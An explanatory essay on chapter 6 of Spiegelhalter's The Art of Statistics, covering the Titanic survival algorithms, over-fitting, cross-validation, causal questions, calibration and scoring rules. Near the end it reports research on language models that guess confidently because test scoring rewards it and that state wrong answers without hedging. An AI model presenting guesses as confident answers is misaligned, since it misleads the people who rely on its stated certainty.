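# David Spiegelhalter on algorithms, prediction and machine learning in The Art of Statistics

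## What the book means by an algorithm

*The Art of Statistics*, published by Pelican in 2019, is an introduction to statistics for general readers. Its author, David Spiegelhalter, is a British statistician at the University of Cambridge and a former president of the Royal Statistical Society. He took part in an earlier wave of machine learning in the 1980s, when he worked on computer-aided diagnosis and on handling uncertainty in artificial intelligence (AI).

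Spiegelhalter starts each topic from a real question, such as the cancer risk from bacon sandwiches or the pattern in the murders committed by the family doctor Harold Shipman, and he uses few equations. He structures the inquiry with the PPDAC cycle (Problem, Plan, Data, Analysis, Conclusion and communication). He wrote the book in opposition to an older style of teaching, in which students learn a set of techniques and apply them mechanically. His aim is data literacy, by which he means the ability to analyse data and to criticise the conclusions other people draw from it.

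Chapter 6, "Algorithms, Analytics and Prediction", runs from page 143 to page 188 of the Pelican edition. It follows a chapter on regression and comes before all the material on margins of error. The reviewer for American Scientist (2020) pointed out that probability theory does not start until page 205. A drawback of this order is that readers see several algorithms compared before they can judge whether the best one came out ahead by chance, and Spiegelhalter has to return to that question in chapter 10.

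### Science and technology

In the first five chapters the purpose is scientific: to find out what is going on. A statistical model, as chapter 5 defines it, splits whatever we observe into a predictable part and a remainder:

observation = deterministic model + residual error

In Chapter 6, Spiegelhalter applies this idea to practical decisions, where somebody wants a formula that will give an answer for each new case with little or no human help. He calls this technology rather than science, and the only test of it is how well it does its limited task.

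A single formula can be used for both prediction and explanation. In 1886 Francis Galton reported the heights of parents and their adult children, and a line through his data predicts that a daughter will be about 0.33 inches taller for each extra inch of her mother's height. Someone who just wants to predict a daughter's height needs to know only how far off such predictions tend to be, but a scientist wants to know why the figure is 0.33 rather than 1, and whether it would hold in another population.

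An algorithm, in the book's glossary, is a rule or formula that turns input variables into an output such as a prediction, a classification or a probability. Classification means working out what kind of situation we are in: is the object in front of the robot a child or a dog? Prediction concerns what will happen next, for instance whether that child will run in front of a self-driving car. Spiegelhalter treats the two as the same job, since both go from a set of observations to a conclusion. (He gives "supervised learning" as another name for classification. Most people in machine learning use the term more widely, for any learning from examples with known answers, and that includes prediction.)

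To build an algorithm, an analyst divides past cases with known outcomes into a training set and a test set. The analyst builds the algorithm with the training set and holds back the test set until the end, then uses it to check how well the finished algorithm does on cases not used to build it. Spiegelhalter considers looking at the test set early to be serious cheating. His main example, predicting who survived the *Titanic*, follows this procedure.

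Data sets have grown since Spiegelhalter's youth. He describes their size with *n*, the number of cases, and *p*, the number of features recorded for each case. When he started out, an *n* above 100 counted as big and *p* was usually below 10. Genetics then produced studies with few people but enormous numbers of measurements on each. Now both *n* and *p* are large at companies such as Facebook, which has billions of users and a long record of posts and likes for each one. Algorithms built on data of this size are often black boxes, meaning that nobody can follow how they get from input to output, either because the process is too complex or because the owner keeps it secret. Chapter 6 has objections to these algorithms that concern more than their accuracy.

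### Four traditions of modelling

Chapter 5 ends with a rough comparison of how different professions build models. Statisticians tend to favour fairly simple formulas for associations, such as the line fitted to Galton's height data. Applied mathematicians write down the physics of a process and simulate it, as weather forecasters do. Computer scientists derive a complex algorithm from huge numbers of past examples, perhaps to recommend books to an online shopper. Economists favour regression models that "claim to reach causal conclusions". Spiegelhalter admits that these are huge generalisations and thinks the professional barriers are coming down. Software now offers most of the methods, so an analyst can try several and keep whichever performs best.

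Stuart Ritchie, who reviewed the book for *The Spectator* in April 2019, noticed the word "claim" in Spiegelhalter's description of the economists. Ritchie thought Spiegelhalter was hinting at scepticism without giving his reasons. Part of the reason appears a few pages earlier in the same chapter, where Spiegelhalter discusses a Swedish study that linked education to brain tumours. Its researchers adjusted for age, income, marital status and more, but he remarks that such adjustment can never be wholly adequate. Educated people may seek out better health care and so get more diagnoses. The same worry applies to any causal claim that an economist draws from a regression on observational data, though Spiegelhalter doesn't make the connection himself.

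Spiegelhalter warns that a model, whatever tradition it comes from, is a map and not the territory. A crude map is good enough for driving between cities but not for walking in the hills. His example of people forgetting this is the financial crisis of 2007–8. Financial firms used complex models to work out the risk of bundles of mortgages, and the models assumed only a moderate correlation between mortgage failures. They worked well while the property market boomed. When conditions changed, mortgages failed in large numbers, and it became clear that the models had grossly underestimated the risk.

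Spiegelhalter gives no figures here, but an invented bundle shows how much hangs on that one assumption. Take 100 mortgages, each with a 5% chance of failing. On average five will fail, whatever the correlation. The spread around five is another matter. If ρ is the correlation between any two mortgages, the standard deviation of the number of failures is

√(100 × 0.05 × 0.95 × (1 + 99ρ))

This is about 2 when ρ is zero, about 7 when ρ is 0.1, and over 15 when ρ is 0.5. An investor with enough money to cover ten or twelve failures would be quite safe when ρ is zero but in real danger when it is 0.5, although the average loss is the same. A run of good years would do little to reveal the difference. Spiegelhalter's main complaint is that senior managers trusted the models without realising how weak their basis was.

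### Associations and causes

Towards the end of chapter 6, Spiegelhalter says that many of the problems with algorithms arise because they model associations, not the underlying causal processes. He relies on the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguishes three kinds of question. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sets out the distinction in full.

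Questions of association are about what we should expect to see, given what we have seen. For example, a shop can tell from its sales records that a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. Pearl writes such a quantity as P(y | x), the probability of y given that we observe x. Questions of intervention are about what will happen if we act, for example if the shop doubles the price. Here he writes P(y | do(x)), because setting x ourselves differs from observing it. Old sales records may include times when the price was high, but whatever made it high may also have affected sales. Counterfactual questions are about how past events would have gone if something had been different, such as whether my headache would have stopped without the aspirin. Even a randomised trial can't answer that for one person, because nobody can repeat the same day without the tablet.

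Pearl's central claim is that a model that can be used to answer counterfactual questions can also be used to answer questions about intervention and association, but that no amount of passively collected data can alone reveal the effect of an action.

Norman Fenton, a computer scientist at Queen Mary University of London, poses a puzzle about two drugs for the same disease in *Bayesian network approach to Drug Economics Decision Making* (2018). In the puzzle, 85% of patients on drug A have a good outcome, compared with 65% on drug B, which costs more. A health authority therefore recommends banning B. Fenton says this decision is not rational.

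Here is one way that could come about, with numbers made up for the purpose. Suppose doctors keep drug B mainly for severe cases.

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 1,440 patients, 90% good outcomes | 100 patients, 95% good outcomes |
| Severe cases | 160 patients, 40% good outcomes | 300 patients, 55% good outcomes |
| All cases | 1,600 patients, 85% good outcomes | 400 patients, 65% good outcomes |

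Drug B is better for mild cases and better for severe ones, and still looks worse overall. To find what would happen if everyone took the same drug, Pearl's method averages the results within each level of severity, Z, using the proportions in the whole group of patients:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z) P(Z)

Of the 2,000 patients, 77% are mild cases and 23% severe. So if all of them took drug A, 0.77 × 90% + 0.23 × 40% = 78.5% would do well. For drug B the sum is 0.77 × 95% + 0.23 × 55% = 85.8%, so the ban would do harm.

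The analyst can't tell from the table alone whether to make this correction. It is right only if severity came first and influenced the choice of drug, and that information has to come from outside the data. If Z were something the drug changed, such as blood pressure a month into treatment, the same calculation on the same figures could give a wrong answer. Pearl adds that better fitting does not solve this problem. Deep-learning researchers had objected that, unlike ordinary curve-fitters, they take care to avoid over-fitting. He replied that any system that only optimises some property of observed data stays at the level of association.

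That level is enough for many tasks. In a review of Pearl's popular book, Fenton and two colleagues argued that machine vision and language processing succeed by optimisation alone. This fits Spiegelhalter's idea of technology fairly well, since a phone can recognise speech without a theory of why people talk.

Fenton later reviewed *The Art of Statistics*, in August 2019. His *Book Review* calls it superb and lists the "understated role of causal models" among some minor concerns, which he attributes to limits of space and audience. He was bothered by the example of using statistics to identify hospitals with unusually poor results, which he thought clearly needed a causal model.

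He has a point. In chapter 1 Spiegelhalter compares deaths after children's heart surgery in Bristol, 62 between 1991 and 1995, with the 32 that average British risks would have produced. Whether the comparison is fair depends on how ill the children were at each hospital, and American Scientist also questioned whether patients at different hospitals are comparable. Spiegelhalter warns that famous hospitals may take the hardest cases, and that good results may attract patients, rather than more patients leading to good results. But he gives these warnings in words, one at a time. Chapter 4 is about causation and has a table on Simpson's paradox, the reversal in the drug example above, yet the book's list of figures includes no causal diagram. Readers learn that correlation isn't causation, but they learn less about what to do when no trial is possible.

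### The 2019 remarks in late 2026

Spiegelhalter wrote that "narrow" AI had been very successful at closely prescribed tasks such as translation, speech recognition and the game of Go, but that "general" AI, with imagination and super-human everyday skills, was beyond machines, at least for the time being. After describing Pearl's questions about interventions and counterfactuals, he said that AI was "a long way" from answering them.

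The distinction between narrow and general AI no longer holds. In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave general-purpose language models written reports of problems in simulated greenhouses, bioreactors, data centres and hospital wards. The models chose experiments, wrote code to analyse the results and recommended a remedy. A system that can attempt all of this is not narrow as the term was used in 2019, even if it falls short of Spiegelhalter's description of general AI.

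Results on causal questions are more mixed and depend heavily on who frames the question. Many earlier tests supplied everything the model needed. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes the best known, CLadder, a set of about 10,000 problems that state the causal structure and the relevant numbers, so the model only has to calculate the answer. Chen and colleagues instead made the models gather their own evidence. In one part of the study, the question named the effect of interest, and the model had to request data or run interventions to answer. Nine of the 17 models scored at least 96% on the basic questions. On harder ones, such as choosing a treatment that helps without harming a protected group, the best score was 94%.

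The other part was closer to real investigation. A production system's output has dropped, and the model has 15 experiments to find out why. It can adjust about 25 controls. To pass, it must recommend a fix that recovers at least 90% of the best possible improvement and give a broadly correct account of the causes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had been among the best when the question was given, passed in less than 4%. When a system had two independent causes of failure, no model repaired it more than 6% of the time.

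Some of the difficulty came from the rules. The researchers gave models only their latest result and their own notes. When they gave GPT-6 Astra the whole history, its pass rate rose from 41% to 56%. A simple script that ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tested them found a working fix in 51% of cases, against 53% for GPT-6 Astra. The script could not explain the mechanism well, but it hardly needed to, because testing the controls showed which ones worked.

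Sceptics doubt that such performance reflects any causal reasoning. According to *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), the gains on questions about intervention probably come from better pattern completion over causal-sounding text, because results get sharply worse when the variables are renamed. This explanation does not easily account for the results of the repair test. Chen and colleagues assigned each control's causal role at random so that textbook knowledge of greenhouses would be unreliable. GPT-6 Astra still found the fix in 83% of the cases where the hidden cause could be reached through only one setting.

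The sceptical case is stronger for counterfactuals. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 open-ended questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 64.62%. The score measures quality rather than the share of right answers, because such questions have no single right answer. Half of it depends on whether the text of the answer supports each causal link, and half on how well the answer covers the important mechanisms and constraints. Another AI model marked the answers. The models often skipped steps or drifted back towards describing the world as it is. GPT-5.5 is a generation older than GPT-6 Astra, so its score is a lower bound for the best systems of late 2026.

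"A long way" has therefore aged badly for questions about interventions, at least when they are posed clearly, and rather better for counterfactuals. Pearl's argument about data still holds, because the models in the repair test could act and see what happened instead of relying only on passive data. The algorithms that Spiegelhalter builds in chapter 6 cannot do this. A passenger list may show that first-class travellers on the *Titanic* survived more often, but we cannot learn from the list alone whether a man who drowned in third class would have lived with a better ticket.

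## Predicting who survived the Titanic, and over-fitting

In chapter 6, Spiegelhalter asks whether Francis William Somerton, who died on the *Titanic* at the age of 30, was unlucky or never had much of a chance. Somerton left Ilfracombe in north Devon in 1912 to make his fortune in the United States, while his wife and young daughter stayed behind. He paid £8 1s. for a third-class ticket on the ship, which hit an iceberg on its maiden voyage. Spiegelhalter grew up near Ilfracombe, where the churchyard has a memorial to Somerton.

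He tries to answer by building algorithms that predict which passengers survived. He admits that nobody will ever need such a forecast, but the exercise is popular. Kaggle, which hosts data-science contests, runs a *Titanic* competition with thousands of teams, and Spiegelhalter copies its format.

### The passengers and two simple rules

The data cover 1,309 passengers and include their names, titles, ages, class of travel, fares, relatives on board and where they boarded. Spiegelhalter drew 897 of them at random as his training set and kept the other 412 as his test set.

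Spiegelhalter also had to tidy the records, which took some judgement. Eighteen passengers had no fare, so he gave them the median fare for their class. He combined the counts of relatives into a single figure for family size. He changed "Mlle" and "Ms" to "Miss" and "Mme" to "Mrs", and grouped titles such as countess and colonel under "rare title". Another analyst could reasonably have made different choices, such as using the cabin numbers to work out where on the ship people slept. Spiegelhalter says he could no doubt have done it better.

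Before building an algorithm, Spiegelhalter tries two crude rules on the training set. Predicting that nobody survived is right for 61% of passengers, and predicting that all women and no men survived is right for 78%. An algorithm therefore needs to beat 78% to be useful, and it can improve on the second rule only for the roughly 200 passengers that rule gets wrong.

### A tree with four questions

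Spiegelhalter's first real algorithm is a classification tree. Software builds the tree from the top down. It tries every available question on the whole training set, keeps the one that best separates survivors from those who died, and repeats the search within each of the two groups that question creates.

Gini impurity is a common measure of how mixed a group is. It equals 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the proportion who survived, so it is 0 if everyone in the group had the same fate and 0.5 if the group is evenly split. In the full training set 39% survived, so the impurity is 0.48. Passengers with the title "Mr" make up 58% of the set and 16% of them survived, so about 71% of everyone else did. Splitting the set by this title lowers the average impurity, weighted by group size, to 0.33. That is a big drop for one question, and whether a passenger is a "Mr" is the question at the top of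 the tree.

The finished tree has three more questions and sorts the passengers into five groups. It predicts survival for any group in which more than half the passengers survived.

| Group | Survived in training set | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Title "Mr" | 16% | Died |
| Other titles, third class, family of five or more | 3% | Died |
| Other titles, third class, smaller family | 60% | Survived |
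| First or second class, rare title | 37% | Died |
| First or second class, any other title | 93% | Survived |

The main text of chapter 6 mistakenly says that the 60% belongs to large families. The diagram's caption says that smaller families survived, and so do the slides for Spiegelhalter's *Making Algorithms Trustworthy* (2018), a talk to machine-learning researchers, in which "at least 5 in family" leads to the 3%.

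The tree has no question about sex because titles already provide most of that information. Titles also distinguish boys, who were "Master", from men. The question about rare titles helps for a similar reason, since most people with those titles were men, such as majors and clergymen.

The tree is 82% accurate on the training set and 81% accurate on the test set. The rule about women and men gets 79% of the test set right, so the tree correctly classifies only about eight more of the 412 passengers.

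### Somerton's score

The tree gives Somerton a 16% chance of survival, but that is the figure for every "Mr" on board, including the rich ones. Spiegelhalter's logistic regression takes more of his circumstances into account. It has a starting score of 3.20, to which we add or subtract an amount for each relevant feature. Somerton loses 2.30 for travelling in third class, 3.86 for being "Mr" and 0.38 for being in a family of one, and he gets 1.43 back for being a man in third class:

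*S* = 3.20 − 2.30 − 3.86 + 1.43 − 0.38 = −1.91

To turn the score into a probability, we use

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*S*)) = 1/(1 + e^1.91) ≈ 13%

The 1.43 corrects for an overlap between the two big deductions, and doesn't mean that third class was good for men. Most men died whatever their class, so travelling in third reduced a man's chance of survival less than a woman's. Without this correction, Somerton's chance would come out at 3%.

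The same coefficients can be applied to other passengers and compared with the tree.

| Passenger | Score | Regression | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somerton | −1.91 | 13% | 16% |
| The same, but in second class | −1.04 | 26% | 16% |
| Woman alone, third class | 0.52 | 63% | 60% |
| Woman in a family of six, third class | −1.38 | 20% | 3% |
| Woman alone, second class | 2.82 | 94% | 93% |

The two algorithms mostly agree. They differ on large families because the regression subtracts the same 0.38 for every relative, whereas the tree's prediction drops suddenly at five. Both give large families a worse chance of survival, which is another reason to think the sentence about the 60% is a mistake.

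Either algorithm would therefore have predicted Somerton's death, although roughly one in seven men like him survived.

### Too many questions

Software can keep adding questions to a tree as long as some group still includes both survivors and people who died. The overgrown tree on Spiegelhalter's slides has eleven questions, including whether the fare was below £7.80 and whether it was below £7.70. That difference of two shillings is unlikely to have decided who got into a lifeboat.

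In the book, the overgrown tree is 83% accurate on the training set, compared with 82% for the small tree. On the test set both are 81% accurate, but the overgrown tree's probabilities are worse. This is over-fitting, because the extra questions describe chance features of the training set, which Spiegelhalter calls noise rather than signal. The case is mild, and someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the extra questions were useless rather than harmful.

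Spiegelhalter takes a funnier example of over-fitting from the cartoonist Randall Munroe, who collected rules that had held in every American presidential election until one broke them. Before 1996, no Democratic president without combat experience had beaten an opponent whose first name was worth more in Scrabble. That year Bill Clinton (6 points) beat Bob Dole (7). With enough features to choose from, somebody can always find a rule that fits the past perfectly.

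Extra detail brings us closer to the individual case, but it can make predictions worse because it leaves fewer people to base them on. Spiegelhalter imagines using a huge database to estimate your chance of living to eighty. We might find 10,000 people of your age and social position, of whom 8,000 reached eighty, and estimate 80%. Or we might keep matching on details such as weight, blood pressure and smoking until only two people are left. If one of them reached eighty, the estimate is 50%.

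He gives no margins of error here, but they are easy to add. The standard error of a proportion, which is roughly how far it tends to be from the truth through chance alone, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

This is 0.4 percentage points for the 10,000 people and 35 points for the two close matches. An estimate from two people can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

The large group has a different fault, which is that its members are not much like you. Statisticians call this kind of error bias and the chance kind variance, and the two add up:

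expected squared error = bias² + variance

If your true chance is 70% because you smoke, the estimate from the large group is about 10 percentage points too high. It has almost no variance, so its expected squared error is 0.1² = 0.01. Two perfect matches have no bias, so their expected squared error is just their variance, 0.7 × 0.3/2 = 0.105, which is about ten times as large. We would need 21 perfect matches to do as well as the 10,000 rough ones. A tree with too many questions has the same problem, because each new question leaves fewer passengers in each group.

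### Pruning by cross-validation

Regularization, one protection against over-fitting, lets a model have many features but pulls their effects towards zero. Spiegelhalter covers it in one sentence and spends longer on cross-validation, which he used to set the complexity of his small tree and to tune the chapter's other algorithms.

The usual way to build a tree is to grow one that is much too big and then prune it. How much to prune depends on a complexity parameter. In a simple version, the software looks for the pruned tree with the lowest value of

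training errors + α × number of final groups

where α is the price of a group. The small tree has five final groups and the overgrown one, with eleven questions, has twelve. Going by the rounded accuracies, the overgrown tree makes perhaps nine fewer errors on the training set. If α is 1, the seven extra groups cost 7 and save 9, so they stay. If α is 2 they cost 14, and the software prunes them away.

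The training errors can't tell us what α should be, since they nearly always favour a bigger tree. The test set could, but using it for this would spoil it. Cross-validation gets the answer from the training set alone:

1. Divide the 897 passengers at random into ten parts of about 90.
2. Choose a value of α. Leave out one part, grow and prune a tree on the other nine, and measure how well it predicts the part left out.
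3. Do this for each part in turn and average the ten results.
4. Repeat with other values of α, and keep the value with the best average.
5. Use that value to grow and prune a new tree on all 897 passengers.

The analyst uses the 412 passengers in the test set only after choosing α. They are still necessary because the winning value probably did well partly by luck, so its average slightly overstates its performance. Kaggle has a similar problem, because competitors see their scores on one part of its test set during the contest and can adjust their algorithms to suit. It therefore bases the final ranking on another part.

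### Models that fit everything

Spiegelhalter says that as a tree grows, its performance on the parts of the data left out tends to improve up to a point and then get worse. A graph of this error against complexity is U-shaped. A few months before his book came out, *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) showed that the error can fall again as complexity increases further.

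In one experiment, researchers trained models with more and more adjustable parameters to recognise handwritten digits from 10,000 examples. The error on new digits fell and then rose, as expected. It peaked when a model had just enough parameters to fit every training example exactly, and at that point the model was useless. With still more parameters, the error fell again, to below its earlier minimum. The researchers called this double descent.

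Their explanation is that a model with barely enough parameters to pass through every point can only do so with a contorted curve. A much larger model can pass through the same points in countless ways, and their training method produces a smooth one. They also fitted curves to just ten points, and the curve with 4,000 features was visibly smoother than the one with 40.

This doesn't justify the overgrown *Titanic* tree. Belkin and colleagues accepted that a single tree follows the usual U-shaped error curve. In their experiment, error began its second descent only when they stopped enlarging one tree and started averaging many full-grown ones. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, repeated the experiment and found that this change of method fully explained the second descent. By making the switch earlier or later, they could move the peak or remove it.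 When they measured complexity by the number of parameters a model effectively uses for new cases, the U-shaped curve returned.

Large neural networks are a harder test of the old rule, since they often fit their training data almost perfectly and still predict well. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that the reason is a soft preference for simple solutions. He demonstrates it with polynomials, curves that can have more bends the more powers of *x* they include. His allows powers up to 15 but charges more for the higher ones:

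loss = misfit to the data + Σ γ^*j* *w*ⱼ², with γ > 1

Here *w*ⱼ is the coefficient of *x* to the power *j*. The curve bends only as much as is justified by the data. In his tests it did at least as well as both a plain quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of the same size, with either few or many data points. This is a form of regularization, so Spiegelhalter's one sentence about regularization gives more of the answer than his pages on pruning.

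It is unclear how much double descent matters in practice. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that it is not expected when developers use suitable regularization, as they normally do, and that it is generally absent from studies of how language models improve with size. A perfect fit to the training data can also be harmful. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) deals with models that generate images and other data by gradually removing noise. When these models over-fit, they reproduce their training examples instead of making new ones.

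Spiegelhalter's warning that algorithms should not get too complicated is therefore right for the trees he was discussing, but too general. A perfect score on the training set no longer proves that a model has over-fitted. Cross-validation remains useful because it measures errors on cases left out of training and doesn't assume that error follows a U-shaped curve as complexity increases. But an analyst who stops adding complexity when the error first rises could still miss a better, more complex model.

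### When the model already knows the passengers

A test set is useful only if its answers are new to the algorithm. Spiegelhalter fitted his trees and regressions to only the 897 training passengers, but developers train large language models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where the *Titanic* data are widely available.

In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the records and fates of twenty passengers and asked it to predict whether others survived. It was right 96% of the time, compared with 79% for logistic regression. Such high accuracy is suspicious, because no algorithm in Spiegelhalter's book gets above 81% on his test set, and passengers with very similar records often had different fates.

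The researchers then altered details that have little to do with survival, such as names and stray digits, and GPT-4's accuracy dropped to 82%. When they also removed the column names and rescaled the numbers, it fell to 65%, not much better than predicting that everyone died. In a separate test, GPT-4 could continue the data file from a random place and reproduce the next passenger's row exactly.

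In an earlier paper with the same main title, Bordt, Nori and Caruana (2024) write that such models "have, in effect, been fit to the test set". For comparison they used Spaceship Titanic, an invented data set that Kaggle released in 2022, after those models' training data ended. GPT-4 scored 69% on it and logistic regression scored 77%.

Evidence about other models is less direct. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues, 2025) tested open models from Mistral, Alibaba and Meta, which could recite almost none of the *Titanic* file. The researchers hid about a fifth of the details in a passenger's row and offered five possible answers. All six models in the final comparison beat random guessing, which the researchers count as a sign of contamination. This is weak evidence, since general knowledge about fares and classes in 1912 would also help. The models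 did much worse when the researchers disguised the column names and categories, but either contamination or general knowledge could explain that. The study doesn't measure how much contamination inflates the accuracy of a model's predictions.

Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, used a neater test, although they did not try it on the *Titanic*. They removed every example of one category from the data they showed to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then asked it to classify cases from that category. A model relying only on the examples it was shown would score zero. Claude gave the original labels almost perfectly for two famous data sets, on irises and breast cancer, so it must have encountered these data sets before.

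*The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) examined five papers on language models and tables. All five used public data, and none had checked for contamination. One tested its model on 169 Kaggle data sets, including the *Titanic*.

Splitting the passengers at random, as Spiegelhalter did, can't solve this problem, because the model may have been trained on both halves. The safest test uses data that were unpublished when the model was trained. Such data don't stay safe for long. Spaceship Titanic has been online since 2022, so newer models may well have been trained on it too.

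## Scoring probabilities, from rain forecasts to the Titanic contest

Kaggle ranks the entries in its *Titanic* competition by accuracy, the percentage of passengers classified correctly. Spiegelhalter calls accuracy a very crude measure because it ignores how confident each prediction was. His simple tree gives a man titled "Mr" a 16% chance of survival and a woman from a large third-class family a 3% chance. Both are scored as the same prediction, "died", although the woman's survival would be much more surprising.

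### Sensitivity, specificity and the ROC curve

Accuracy also combines two kinds of error, which medical testing measures separately using sensitivity and specificity. Here, sensitivity is the percentage of survivors the algorithm classifies correctly, and specificity is the same percentage for those who died. On the training set, the simple tree has a sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of 84%.

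Sensitivity and specificity both depend on the threshold for predicting survival, which is usually 50% for this tree. If we raise it to 70%, the tree predicts survival only for the group with a 93% survival rate. Sensitivity drops to 0.50 and specificity rises to 0.98, so we miss half the survivors but hardly ever predict survival for someone who died. The choice of threshold depends on which of these two mistakes is worse.

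A Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate, which is 1 minus specificity, for every possible threshold. Analysts of radar signals developed it in the Second World War.

| Threshold for predicting survival | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| So high that nobody qualifies | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| So low that everybody qualifies | 1 | 1 |

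If we join these four points with straight lines, the area underneath is 0.005 + 0.090 + 0.748, or about 0.84, which matches the area the book gives for the training set. Thresholds below 50% add a few more corners, but they lie too close to the last line to change the area much. An algorithm that assigns probabilities at random has an area of 0.5, and a perfect one has an area of 1.

On the test set, the tree's area under the ROC curve is 0.82. Spiegelhalter explains this as an 82% chance that a randomly chosen survivor gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-survivor. Strictly, a tie should count as half, as in the definition in *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019). The tree has only five groups, so ties are common. In the training set, about a quarter of survivor and non-survivor pairs tie, mostly because both passengers were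 "Mr".

The area depends only on the order of the probabilities. If we halved every passenger's predicted chance of survival, the area would stay at 0.82 even though the probabilities would be badly wrong.

### What a 70% chance of rain should mean

Spiegelhalter uses weather forecasting to explain how to judge the quality of the probabilities themselves. Forecasters use a detailed computer model of the atmosphere, and each run predicts either rain or no rain at a particular place and time. To get a probability, they run the model perhaps fifty times from slightly different starting conditions. If it rains in five of the fifty runs, they announce a 10% chance of rain.

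Rain forecasts are well calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Checking this takes many days, because a single day can't show whether a forecast of 70% was right. Spiegelhalter checks the simple tree by plotting its probabilities against the proportions of test passengers who survived, and he finds it well calibrated. The check is weak for the tree's two smallest groups, which probably had only about a dozen test passengers between them.

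Calibration isn't enough by itself. In a town where it rains on one day in five, a forecaster could say 20% every day and be perfectly calibrated without ever looking at the sky. The meteorologist Glenn Brier described a score in 1950 that rewards both calibration and the ability to tell wet days from dry ones:

*B* = (1/*n*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ)²

Here *p*ᵢ is the stated probability for day *i*, and *x*ᵢ is 1 if it rained and 0 if it didn't. In the book's invented week, the forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on Monday. Monday is dry, so it adds 0.1² = 0.01. The average over the week is 0.11.

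That number means little until we compare it with the score of someone with no skill, who says 20% every day because that is the long-run average for the time of year. This forecaster scores 0.28, which is what we get from two wet days out of five:

(2 × 0.8² + 3 × 0.2²)/5 = 0.28

The skill score is the proportion by which the real forecaster reduces this score, 1 − 0.11/0.28 = 0.61. The example makes the forecaster look rather too good, because it rained twice as often as usual that week. Over many ordinary weeks, always saying 20% would score 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Spiegelhalter reports that real rain forecasts have a skill score of about 0.4 for the next day and 0.2 for a week ahead.

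### Why the errors are squared

In a footnote, Spiegelhalter says that averaging the plain errors, rather than their squares, would be "a big, big mistake", because it gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate. With plain errors, a forecast of a 10% chance of rain would score 0.1 on a dry day instead of 0.01.

Suppose the true chance of rain is *q* and the forecaster says *p*. The expected squared error is

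*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The forecaster cannot change the last term, and the other is smallest when *p* = *q*, so the best policy is to state the true chance. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. The expected absolute error is *q* + (1 − 2*q*)*p*, a straight line in *p*, so the best forecast is either 0% or 100% unless *q* is exactly 50%. Here are the results when the true chance is 10%.

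| Forecast | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 20% | 0.10 | 0.26 |

A forecaster judged by absolute error would say 0% and would be caught out by rain one day in ten.

### Language models that guess

Many tests of language models have a similar fault. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compared the models to students who guess at hard exam questions. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), several of the most widely cited tests work this way, including GPQA (hard science questions) and SWE-bench (software problems). The paper also reports that the people who rate answers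 during training often prefer confident ones, which further encourages guessing. Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of the main tests, because adding separate tests for made-up answers would leave the incentive to guess in place.

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of doubt in the wording of models' answers. They asked five models with downloadable weights 142 factual questions, once in full and once with a crucial detail missing. A question about Geronimo's tribe, for example, became "Of which tribe was this chief?" When the detail was missing, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer only about a third of the time. When they did answer, they were wrong 52% of the time, compared with 39% for the full questions. Across both versions, three-quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might".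 Hedging distinguished wrong answers from right ones little better than chance, with an ROC area of 0.56.

Some models do better when researchers ask for a probability. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and used the Brier score to mark their stated confidence. Some questions were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. With four options, someone who guesses at random and states 25% confidence should average 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Five of the models did worse than that, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367. The best two, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question, who scored 0.105.

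The researchers emphasise that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated. This is poor evidence that accuracy and calibration are separate qualities, because its Brier score equals the winner's to three decimal places, and the Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. A much stronger piece of evidence is that five models failed to beat honest guessing even though several were reasonably accurate.

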